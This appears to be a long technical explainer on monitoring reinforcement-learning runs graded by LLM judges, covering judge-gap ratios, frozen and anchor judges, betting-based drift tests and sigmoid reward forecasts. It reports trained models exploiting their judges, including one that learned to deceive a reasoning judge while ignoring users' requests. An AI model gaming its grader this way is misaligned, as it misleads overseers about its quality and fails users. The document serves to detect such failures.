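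A ratio also needs a meaningful zero. On a rubric with only positive weights, zero means the answer met no criteria. Reward model scores have no meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every score leaves the model's preferences unchanged. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the initial language model averaged zero, which would make a ratio useless at the start of the run. They rescaled the scores and compared differences instead.

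The choice between a gap and a ratio can change which run looks worse. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the gap between the two judges' scores was 48.1 points in the smallest science model's base run and 40.3 points in the largest medical model's. The ratios of the average scores were nearly equal, at 2.40 and 2.43.

The table's last row probably comes closest to a real rubric judge. In the step-600 data, the training judge accepted about 81% of the medical criteria that the stronger judge rejected, and 80% in science. If c is this false-credit rate and the training judge makes no errors in the other direction, then

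T = F + c(1 − F) = c + (1 − c)F

With c fixed at 0.8, a real decline in quality from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers the training judge's score from 0.92 to 0.90 and widens the gap from 0.32 to 0.40, even though the judge hasn't changed. A wider gap therefore doesn't prove judge inflation. But for any fixed c below 1, both scores must move in the same direction. When one rises while the other falls, as in the base runs, at least one judge's error has changed. Yang and colleagues likewise rely on the curves moving apart and decline to interpret the size of the gap. An engineer who has verdicts on individual criteria can also track c directly.

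### Why both judges should grade the same answers

Grading the same answers with both judges makes the difference less noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models that answer the same n questions, and it holds equally for two judges that grade the same n answers:

variance of the mean difference = [Var(T) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(T, F)] / n

Here T and F are the two judges' scores for a single answer. If both judges tend to score the same answers highly, their covariance is positive, which reduces the variance. The covariance term would disappear if they graded separate sets of answers.

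In the earlier example of a slice with 200 prompts, the difference between means from separate answers has a standard error of 0.04. If the judges grade the same answers and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.018. An inflation of 0.12 then stands out by nearly seven standard errors instead of three. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance halves. (Miller's own worked example gives a reduction of one third for that correlation, but the formula gives one half.)

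The reduction in noise can be large because both judges score the same sampled answers to the same questions, so their scores share both kinds of noise that Wang separates. Two checkpoints tested on the same questions share only the noise from the choice of questions. The difference between the judges' scores then reflects only their own disagreement.

The two judges can disagree considerably. The correlation between their verdicts, calculated from the shares of accepted and rejected criteria at step 600, is only 0.21 in the medical run and 0.31 in the science run. Grading the same answers therefore reduced the variance by only about 20% and 28%. Scores for whole answers may correlate more strongly, since they average over several criteria. The reduction shrinks as a training judge comes to accept nearly everything, because its verdicts then barely distinguish the criteria an answer meets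 from those it doesn't.

### What the comparison cancels

The table applies the comparison to the running example.

| Situation | Difference | Ratio | Frozen judge's change since start | Frozen judge minus expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: healthy slice | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| B: degraded slice | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| C: judge inflation | 0.12 | 1.25 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
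| D: whole run lags | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| E: slow but healthy slice | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.02 | 0.00 |

The ratio flags C, which both the fixed baseline and the aggregate trend missed. Slow progress and real degradation each affect both scores equally, so the ratio raises no false alarm in E but also shows none of the 0.08 loss in B and D, where it is exactly 1.00, as in the healthy slice.

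An engineer therefore also has to follow the frozen judge's own score over time. That was enough in the rubric runs because the score rose and then fell, which shows without a forecast that the model lost something it recently had. Slices B, D and E are harder to tell apart because the frozen judge's score has risen by 0.02 in all three. Only the last column, which requires an expected score, separates the damaged slices from the healthy one. Subtracting the aggregate trend from the frozen judge's scores would correctly flag B, but it would also flag E, which is healthy, and miss D.

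The frozen judge's score is also the noisier of the two signals, because having two judges grade the same answers doesn't reduce the noise in how that score changes between checkpoints.

### Blind spots that both judges share

If both judges make the same mistake, the difference between their scores stays at zero while the frozen judge's score rises. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in training. They taught small judges to imitate the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, then trained language models against the small judges and evaluated the results with the larger judge.

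When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the training judge's score rose and the larger frozen judge's eventually fell. Other small judges reasoned before scoring, which they had learned from the frozen judge's reasoning. When models were trained against these judges, both scores rose to high levels, with a rapid increase after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of the trained models, they found that it had learned to deceive the judge and wasn't doing what users asked. Neither the ratio nor the frozen judge's score would have revealed this. GPT-4.1, which grades a separate benchmark, also preferred this model's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

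When the training judge was a reasoning judge that had not learned from the larger judge's reasoning, the two judges' scores diverged as usual. The shared blind spot therefore seems to depend on learning from that reasoning, so a model that taught the training judge is a poor choice of frozen judge.

Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among all the frontier judges tested, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

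The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. But the small judges were right just 66% of the time, so an engineer who picks one as the frozen judge gains independence but loses accuracy. In the rubric runs, the difference in strength between GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have protected the comparison more than the difference in developer did, though nobody has tested that pair in this way.

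Adding more frozen judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues estimate the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges by this formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Both results come from fixed test items. Answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps against one judge could expose shared errors that such items don't reveal.

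### The price of a stronger judge

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token, so Yang and colleagues used it only for the periodic tests. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the grading costs. A 600-step science run went through 29,418 prompts about 1.3 times with 16 answers each, so the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded about 610,000 answers. Testing the model on all 703 ResearchQA prompts every 20 steps adds about 21,000 answers, or 3.4% as many. If every answer took the same number of tokens to grade, the stronger judge would cost 70 to 85% as much as the training judge over the whole run.

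Monitoring slices costs more because it needs more prompts. Splitting 703 prompts across twenty slices leaves only about 35 for each. With 200 prompts per slice, the stronger judge would have to grade 120,000 answers, at four to five times the training judge's cost. Testing half as often would halve the number of answers, but a slice could then decline for twice as long before the next test.

### A frozen judge facing new answers

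A frozen judge's error rate can still change during training because the answers it grades keep changing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule out that a stronger judge's errors grew during training, but they point to other signs that the decline was real. Late answers in the base runs consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science all of them hit the length limit.

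In mathematics, an answer key lets researchers measure the judge's error directly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities once, with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, and then froze it. Such a judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct.

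They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against this judge for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of its answers with the answer key. The judge's calibration error, the average distance between its probabilities and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074. A second judge, built on the same model and adjusted with the same labels, had an error of 0.141. The first judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout, and for monitoring, a steady gap matters more than the size of the error.

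The test was demanding in that this judge supplied the reward, so training pushed the model directly toward any weakness in the judge. That doesn't happen with a frozen judge that is kept out of the reward. But the test was a single run of 100 steps, and the medical rubric run showed no decline until after step 200.

The adjustment also carried over less well to other material. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the model only on problems it mostly failed, the frozen judge gave its answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. On the full range of problems, the same judge slightly underestimated how often answers were correct. On programming answers from other models, its calibration error was 0.142 with the adjustment fitted to mathematics. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labeled programming answers reduced the error to 0.090.

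## Checking whether the judge itself has changed: fixed items with human labels

A widening gap between the training judge and a frozen judge can have two causes. The provider may have updated the model behind the training judge, so that it now grades the same answer differently. Or the judge may be unchanged, while the trained model has learned to write answers that the judge overrates. To separate these causes, an engineer can have the current judge re-grade a fixed set of old answers that people have already rated. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, calls these answers anchors and bases a monitor on them.

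| What happened | Training judge minus frozen judge, current answers | Current judge minus human labels, anchor items |
|---|---|---|
| The model got better or worse | no change, if both judges notice | no change |
| Someone changed the training judge | change | change |
| The model learned to exploit an unchanged judge | change | no change |
| The frozen judge became less accurate on new answers | change | no change |

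The anchors' old answers and human labels never change, so nothing the model does can affect them. If the gap between the judge's scores and those labels moves by more than chance allows, the judge must have changed, but the gap doesn't measure the model's quality.

### From a gap to a bet

Li designed the method for deployed products. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and a fall in the stronger judge's scores raises an alarm. The stronger judge runs behind a provider's interface and can change without notice, so an alarm could mean that the product got worse or that the judge became harsher.

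Before monitoring starts, the engineer sets aside the anchor items, 200 in Li's main setup. At every fifth position in the stream of answers, the current strong judge re-scores one anchor drawn at random. If y is the judge's score and h the human label, both from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A g of 0.5 means agreement, and a higher value means the judge scored higher than people did. The baseline q is the average of g over all anchors at the start. A judge that has always scored too high has a baseline above 0.5, so this constant bias raises no alarm.

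The test works like a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each re-scored anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(g − q)

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend on earlier gaps but not on the one about to come. Another gambler bets on a harsher judge and uses q − g instead. For example, with q = 0.5 and λ = 1, four anchors might change the first gambler's wealth like this:

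| Anchor | Human label | Judge's score | g | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 1.406 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.230 |

On average, the judge scored these anchors 0.125 too high. If later anchors had the same mix, the wealth would reach 100 after about 89 of them, or 445 positions in the stream. A bet of 2 would reach 100 after about 54 anchors. But with that bet, a single anchor that people rated 1 and the judge rated 0 would reduce the wealth to zero permanently.

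Li's first dataset has five rating scales, such as helpfulness and correctness. The monitor runs ten gamblers at once, one for each direction on each scale, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100.

### Why continuous checking is safe

If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, so each factor averages exactly 1 whatever the bet. The game is then fair, and no rule for betting or stopping gives the gambler an expected wealth above 1 dollar. If gamblers stop as soon as they reach 100 dollars, their average wealth is at least 100 dollars times the fraction who get there. That average can't exceed 1 dollar, so at most one gambler in a hundred ever reaches 100 dollars. In general, the chance of ever reaching a wealth of b is at most 1/b. This result is called Ville's inequality, though Ville himself called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe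 anytime-valid inference* (2022).

With ten gamblers and a threshold of 100, the chance of any false alarm over the whole run is at most 10%, whether the engineer looks once a week or after every anchor. A gambler's wealth is also informative below the threshold. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) gives the example of a gambler who has multiplied the starting money sixteenfold, which is reasonable evidence whenever one looks.

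An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when it is run once, at a time chosen in advance. Repeating it after every observation creates many more chances for a false alarm, and earlier results in the judge's favor don't count against a later alarm. In a test based on betting, those results are losses that the gambler carries forward, so they make a later alarm harder to reach.

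Li compared the two approaches on streams of 1,200 items, with 60 runs per condition. The usual rolling test, which checks a window of recent gaps at the 5% level after each new anchor, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold set on 60 streams without a change. Its false alarm rate was 8%, but it detected a subtle change of judge in only 8% of runs, compared with 97% for the betting test.

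### The anchors have to win a race

The main monitor tracks the product itself. It divides the stream into 30 cells, one for each combination of six topics and five rating scales. In each cell, a gambler bets that the strong judge's average score has fallen more than 0.05 below the healthy level measured beforehand. The alarm threshold is 300, which again caps the total risk of a false alarm at 10%.

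Li's rule combines the two sets of alarms into a verdict. If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none". The verdict is "judge" if the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items after the main monitor's alarm, called the guard window. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor has raised none by the time the window closes, the verdict is "system".

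In one run, the judge received a stricter prompt at item 300. The anchors raised an alarm at item 735 and the main monitor at item 1,098, so the verdict was correctly that the judge had changed. If the main monitor had reached its threshold at item 600, the anchor alarm would have come 135 items later. A guard window of 50 items would then have led to the wrong verdict that the product had degraded, while a window of 150 would still have given the right one.

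The order matters because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main monitor may well raise an alarm even if the product is fine. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the check with 200 anchors, re-scored at every fifth item, took a median of 120 items to respond, and all 60 verdicts were correct. With only 50 anchors, re-scored at every twentieth item, the check took 420 items to respond, and 48 of the 60 verdicts were wrong, with the drop attributed to the product. A more powerful main monitor makes such errors more common unless the anchor check also becomes faster. In tests with the stricter prompt, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 3% with the weakest main monitor to 33% with the strongest.

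A wider guard window corrects many of these errors without adding false "judge" verdicts, because the anchor scores change only when the judge changes. However, the engineer has to wait longer for the window to close before blaming the product.

### Two real changes of judge

Li tested the monitor on one change of model and one change of prompt. In the model change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on four of the five scales. The monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items, or about 100 re-scored anchors. Two of those alarms probably came before the change, since Li's comparison of detectors gives a 97% detection rate for the same setup. On a second dataset of summaries rated on four scales, the monitor detected the replacement in 50 of 60 runs.

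No verdict named the product as the cause, but this was a weak test because the main monitor detects only declines, and a more lenient judge can't cause one.

The stricter prompt was a harder case. It instructed the original judge to choose the lower score when undecided between two, which reduced average scores by up to 0.15 on the first dataset and up to 0.23 on the summaries. In 60 runs per dataset only the judge changed, and in another 60 the product also got worse.

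| Guard window, items | First dataset, "judge" verdicts out of 120 | Summaries, "judge" verdicts out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91 | 115 |
| 150 | 102 | 119 |
| 300 | 110 | 120 |

The paper's text gives 240 of 240 for the last figure, but the printed results cover 120 runs. The larger shift on the summaries helped because the anchors responded after 205 items instead of 370.

Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict even when the product also got worse, reasoning that a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy. So in half of these runs, the correct verdict left a real decline undiagnosed, and the engineer would have to repair the judge before looking for the decline.

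### Testing many slices at once

Li's main monitor needs its 30 cells. When Li pooled the topics, the monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. With separate cells, it detected the same decline in hardly any runs at 10%, about half at 20% and 72% at 30%. Pooling fails because, if six topics are equally common, a fall of 0.30 in one of them lowers the overall mean by 0.05, which is exactly the slack that the monitor allows.

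Each separate test adds a chance of a false alarm, so Li uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk equally among the tests. For twenty slices and a total risk of 10%, each slice is allowed 0.5%, which raises its threshold from 10 to 200. Because wealth multiplies, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. A gambler with steady gains needs 2.3 times as long to reach 200 as to reach 10, and going from 20 slices to 200 adds another 43% to the wait.

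Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, study a less strict alternative, the e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It flags the m slices with the most wealth if each has at least K/(mα), where K is the number of slices and α is the permitted error. With twenty slices and α = 0.1, a single slice needs a wealth of 200 to be flagged, but five slices need only 40 each. The procedure limits the expected share of healthy slices among those flagged, not the chance of any false alarm. Neither correction requires the slices to be independent, which helps when they all share one model and one judge. But the bets in each slice must remain fair even when the data from all the other slices are known.

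The CUSUM can't offer this protection, because it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that if nothing has changed, every slice flagged at that moment is a mistake, however long the wait was. For detectors of this kind, they therefore set a limit on the expected share of false flags that grows in proportion to the expected monitoring time. A limit of 0.001 per check, for instance, allows an expected share of up to 10% if monitoring lasts 100 checks on average.

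The main monitor is divided by topic, but Li's anchors are not, so they are slow to reveal a judge that has changed only on, say, programming questions. Dividing them into six topics would raise the threshold from 100 to 600 and give each topic a sixth of the re-scored anchors. With the same amount of grading, detecting a change in only one topic would then take about eight times as long as detecting an equally large change across all topics takes with the undivided anchors.

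### A bar that has to move during training

A deployed product is supposed to stay as good as it was, so Li's main monitor compares each cell with a fixed bar. In training, a fixed bar has the same fault as the fixed baseline. Every slice in the running example starts at 0.50, so the bar would be 0.45, and the slice scores above it in all five situations. The bar has to rise with the expected score, as in the third column.

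| Situation | Score minus fixed bar | Score minus moving bar | Change in the anchors' gap (y − h) | Eventual verdict with moving bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: healthy slice | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 | none |
| B: degraded slice | +0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | system |
| C: judge inflation | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.12 or 0.00 | judge or none |
| D: whole run lags | +0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | system |
| E: slow but healthy slice | +0.07 | +0.05 | 0.00 | none |

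Li's method doesn't supply the expected score, which has to come from the aggregate trend or a forecast. The betting test remains valid with a moving bar as long as the engineer sets each value of the bar before seeing the score it applies to. But the test's guarantee covers only whether the slice is below the bar. If the bar is too high, a healthy slice will eventually trigger an alarm, which doesn't count as an error under that guarantee.

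Situation C has two possible outcomes because its inflation of 0.12 can arise in two ways. If the provider changed the judge, the anchors will show the change. The engineer might then subtract 0.12 from the slice's score of 0.60 to recover its true quality, 0.48.

That correction assumes that the judge changed by the same amount on the anchors and on the slice. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that it often doesn't. They had old and new versions of three open models grade the same machine learning research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 anchor proposals, but by only 0.11 on a larger pool, a difference that could have been chance. The shift also varied with proposal quality. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 on the weakest third of the pool and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. A model's answers improve during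 training, so a correction estimated from weak early answers could eventually have the wrong sign.

An average score can also hide that a judge has stopped distinguishing between items. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the order of the items has changed, and correcting the average only if neither has happened.

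### When the judge stays the same and the answers change

In the other version of situation C, the judge is unchanged but the model has learned to exploit it, so the anchors don't reveal the problem. This version is probably more common in training, where an engineer can keep the judge's weights and prompt fixed for the whole run. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, for example, the same judge graded throughout, so anchors would not have revealed its growing errors.

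*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) defines "judge drift" as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with human evaluators when the material it grades changes, whereas Li uses the term for a change in the judge itself.

Kleinkop and colleagues tested judges on streams of 500 turns from online shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5. They periodically tuned the judge's prompt to human feedback, but not between items 164 and 265, and they changed the mix of ratings after item 214. In one type of stream, the median error of a judge based on GPT-5.4-nano rose from 0.37 points just before the change to 0.66 just after it, and that of a judge based on Gemma 4 rose from 0.34 to 1.04. The error of another Gemma configuration fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that tuning had fitted some prompts too closely to the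 earlier conversations.

Better answers can cause the same problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from weaker models, then asked them to pick the correct one of two answers from stronger models. On competition mathematics, all nine combinations of judge model and training method were less accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models' answers. Judges trained on strong answers mostly did worse on weak ones, so the drop wasn't simply because strong answers are harder to grade. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points. Agnihotri and Kapoor's frozen judge became overconfident on hard problems. Anchors would not have revealed this, because the judge's scores on the old answers used to calibrate it would have stayed the same.

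The remedy is to keep collecting human labels for new answers. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that people check every week on about 300 fresh items. They keep the mix of judge decisions in the sample fixed so that weeks are comparable, and the judge has to agree with the human raters about as well as they agree with one another. In training, an engineer could label new answers at intervals and also keep the old anchors. If the gap between the judge and the human labels grows on the new answers but not on the old ones, the answers have shifted toward kinds the judge grades poorly. If it grows on both, the judge has probably changed.

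Monitoring individual slices takes many fresh labels. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and the human's has a standard deviation of 0.25 per answer. The mean difference over 300 answers then has a standard error of 0.014, but if those answers were split evenly across twenty slices, each slice would have only 15 answers and a standard error of about 0.065. The inflation of 0.12 in situation C would be less than two standard errors for a single slice.

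An engineer can save labels by checking the answers that the judge rates highest, where inflation is most likely. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does something similar for a model that proposes experiments. Between segments of reinforcement learning, the researchers run some of the highest-rated proposals and add the real results to the records that the reward model consults. A sample chosen this way exaggerates the judge's average error because it is more likely to include overrated answers. It can help correct the judge, but it can show a trend only if the engineer compares it with earlier samples selected by the same rule.

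## Forecasting a slice from its own early curve: the sigmoid fits of ScaleRL

Li's moving bar needs an expected score for each slice, which an engineer can get by fitting a curve to the slice's early scores and extending it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this for whole training runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They wanted to compare training methods without running each to the end, and they combined the best ones into a recipe named ScaleRL. A monitor also needs a curve that predicts a healthy run's later reward, although the study wasn't looking for faults.

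### The curve and how to fit it

The curve is a sigmoid, which looks like a flattened S when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point.

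Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems held out from training. A program checked the answers, so judge inflation couldn't affect the scores. Training batches would have been a poor substitute for this fixed set because ScaleRL drops problems once the model solves them at least 90% of the time, leaving harder ones.

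Fitting the ceiling, midpoint and exponent together was difficult, so Khatri and colleagues tried every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 midpoints, found the best exponent for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because the reward rises quickly and almost in a straight line during that period, before the curve becomes S-shaped.

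### How far ahead the forecasts reached

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours. In a series of 16,000 GPU-hour runs that each changed one ingredient of the recipe, curves fitted to the first half of each run matched the scores in the second half.

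These tests were easier than they sound, because the fits already covered most of the gain. According to the published parameters, the largest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000, so the forecast covered a further rise of at most 0.03. The fits for Scout and the standard 16,000-hour ScaleRL run both ended at 90% of the total gain. An engineer monitoring a slice would want a forecast much earlier, while most of the gain is still to come.

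### Math and code in the same run

The closest evidence for forecasting each slice separately comes from a run that trained one model on both mathematics and code. Khatri and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each domain, and later scores in both domains stayed close to the extrapolated curve. The last two columns follow from the fitted parameters.

| Domain | Ceiling | Exponent | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Share of total gain at 2,000 GPU-hours | At 10,000 |
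|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 | 32% | 93% |
| Code | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 55% | 88% |

The two ceilings are almost the same, but code makes more than half of its gain by 2,000 GPU-hours and then slows. Over the next 8,000 GPU-hours, mathematics makes 61% of its total gain and code only 33%. If both had started at about the same score, the aggregate trend would make healthy code look damaged during that period, and estimating the slope β from the early scores would make this worse. Fitting a separate curve to each slice avoids the problem.

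Khatri and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and they cover two whole domains rather than small slices.

### Why the form of the curve matters

Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the largest run's scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that to 0.74, while the sigmoid's ceiling was 0.645 with either starting point. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late scores alone, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

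The power-law and sigmoid fits differ early on because a power law slows down from the beginning when plotted against the logarithm of compute, while the reward in this run accelerated until its midpoint near 10,900 GPU-hours. A power law can fit that stretch only by staying almost straight, which requires a very high ceiling. Well past the midpoint, the sigmoid formula reduces to a power law, so the two fits agree.

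If a monitor's forecast assumed a ceiling of 1.0, a healthy slice would soon fall short of it and keep falling further behind. Power laws may still work for other measures. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses one to forecast a model's test loss from its early training steps.

### Comparing one score with the forecast

Suppose a slice starts at 0.30 and its fitted curve has a ceiling of 0.70, an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of 1,000 units of compute. The forecast is

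0.30 + 0.40 / (1 + 1,000/C)

which gives 0.50 at C = 1,000 and 0.60 at C = 3,000. If the slice scored 0.50 at 1,000 and scores 0.54 at 3,000, it has gained 0.04 since the earlier checkpoint but is 0.06 below expectation. With 200 prompts and a standard error of 0.028, that shortfall is 2.1 standard errors, just enough for an alarm at two.

The forecast itself has some error. Across three identical ScaleRL runs, the fitted ceiling varied by up to ±0.015, so Khatri and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.02. The table shows the example with this margin applied to the ceiling and the midpoint and exponent held fixed.

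| Ceiling | Forecast at C = 3,000 | Residual | In standard errors | Alarm at two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.585 | −0.045 | 1.6 | no |
| 0.70 | 0.600 | −0.060 | 2.1 | yes |
| 0.72 | 0.615 | −0.075 | 2.7 | yes |

The verdict depends on where the ceiling falls within a margin that comes from 1,000 problems with 16 answers each. At a ceiling of 0.62, the forecast would be exactly 0.54 and there would be no shortfall. A slice with 200 prompts would probably have a wider margin.

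Such an error accumulates in a CUSUM. If the fitted ceiling is 0.02 too high, the forecast at 3,000 is 0.015 too high, about half a standard error, which cancels the whole allowance of 0.5. A healthy slice would then raise a false alarm about every 40 checks instead of every 465.

### Estimating a ceiling before the run reaches it

Early scores contain little information about the ceiling. While C is far below the midpoint, the formula is approximately

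R(C) − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

With B fixed, raising the ceiling and moving the midpoint later can leave the early curve unchanged. The table shows three sigmoids that all start at 0.30 and have an exponent of 1.

| Compute | Ceiling 0.57, midpoint 333 | Ceiling 0.70, midpoint 1,000 | Ceiling 0.90, midpoint 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
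| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3,000 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With a standard error of 0.028, a few scores up to C = 300 could hardly distinguish these curves. But a score of 0.54 at C = 3,000 matches the left-hand curve, and is 0.06 below the middle one and 0.16 below the right-hand one.

Other fields have the same problem. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, discuss failed forecasts of peak oil production and COVID-19 cases. They conclude that sigmoid forecasts tend to be poor unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point, where growth begins to slow. In their simulated epidemic, fits made before the inflection point kept placing it close to the date of the forecast. They also construct a family of curves that grow identically up to half their ceiling, so even unlimited, noise-free early data couldn't be used to determine which ceiling applies.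 Fitting a formula with few parameters still gives a definite ceiling in such cases, which they call "spurious certainty".

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where they trained small language models on human chess games and then on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Most of their runs ended well before the reward leveled off, and the ceiling was "weakly identified", meaning that a wide range of ceilings fitted about equally well. They could estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter models, and larger models would have needed about ten times as much reinforcement learning per run.

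For the other models they used a log-linear form, which approximates the sigmoid by a straight line near a reference point C_ref:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

In a log-linear forecast, each tenfold increase in compute adds b to the reward. Shen and colleagues derive b from the sigmoid as B × ln 10 × (share of the total gain already made) × (gain still to come). At the midpoint of the worked example, b is 1 × 2.30 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.23. The line forecasts 0.61 at C = 3,000, close to the sigmoid's 0.60. At C = 10,000 it forecasts 0.73, which is above the ceiling, while the sigmoid gives 0.66. A healthy slice would then appear to be 0.07 below the forecast. A log-linear forecast avoids guessing the ceiling, but an engineer can use it only a short way ahead.

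The slope also depends on how close a slice is to saturation. On the easiest puzzles, the chess models with 200 and 680 million parameters soon approached saturation and had low slopes, while on harder puzzles most models were still improving. Using the same expected slope for every slice would therefore make the easy ones look degraded.

### When a benchmark's reward is close to a sigmoid

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked for a reason why these curves fit at all. In their mathematical model, a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then writes an answer using it. They prove that the average reward on a benchmark stays close to some log-sigmoid curve, the form that Khatri and colleagues use, under these conditions:

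- Training uses a single prompt.
- The model has stopped getting better at carrying out strategies. All valid strategies earn the same reward and are equally likely, and the invalid ones are equally likely among themselves, so training only shifts probability from invalid to valid ones.
- On every benchmark prompt, this shift carries over and raises the reward, while the skill of writing answers stays as it was.
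- The penalty for moving away from the initial model is close to zero.
- The fit covers a limited stretch of learning. If the probability of a valid strategy rises from a to b over that stretch, the largest error shrinks in proportion to (b − a)² as the stretch gets shorter.

Cheng and colleagues prove a similar result for the log-linear form. In the main text, they say the error is below 1% for stretches of up to 30 percentage points. But in an appendix example where the probability rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the error bounds are 4.9 points for the log-sigmoid and 1.75 points for the log-linear form.

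Real training uses thousands of prompts, so the theorem is at best an idealized explanation. It guarantees that some curve fits a given stretch of training well, but not that the same curve predicts what comes next. It also doesn't cover a slice that training harms, because it requires the strategies that training favors to help on every prompt.

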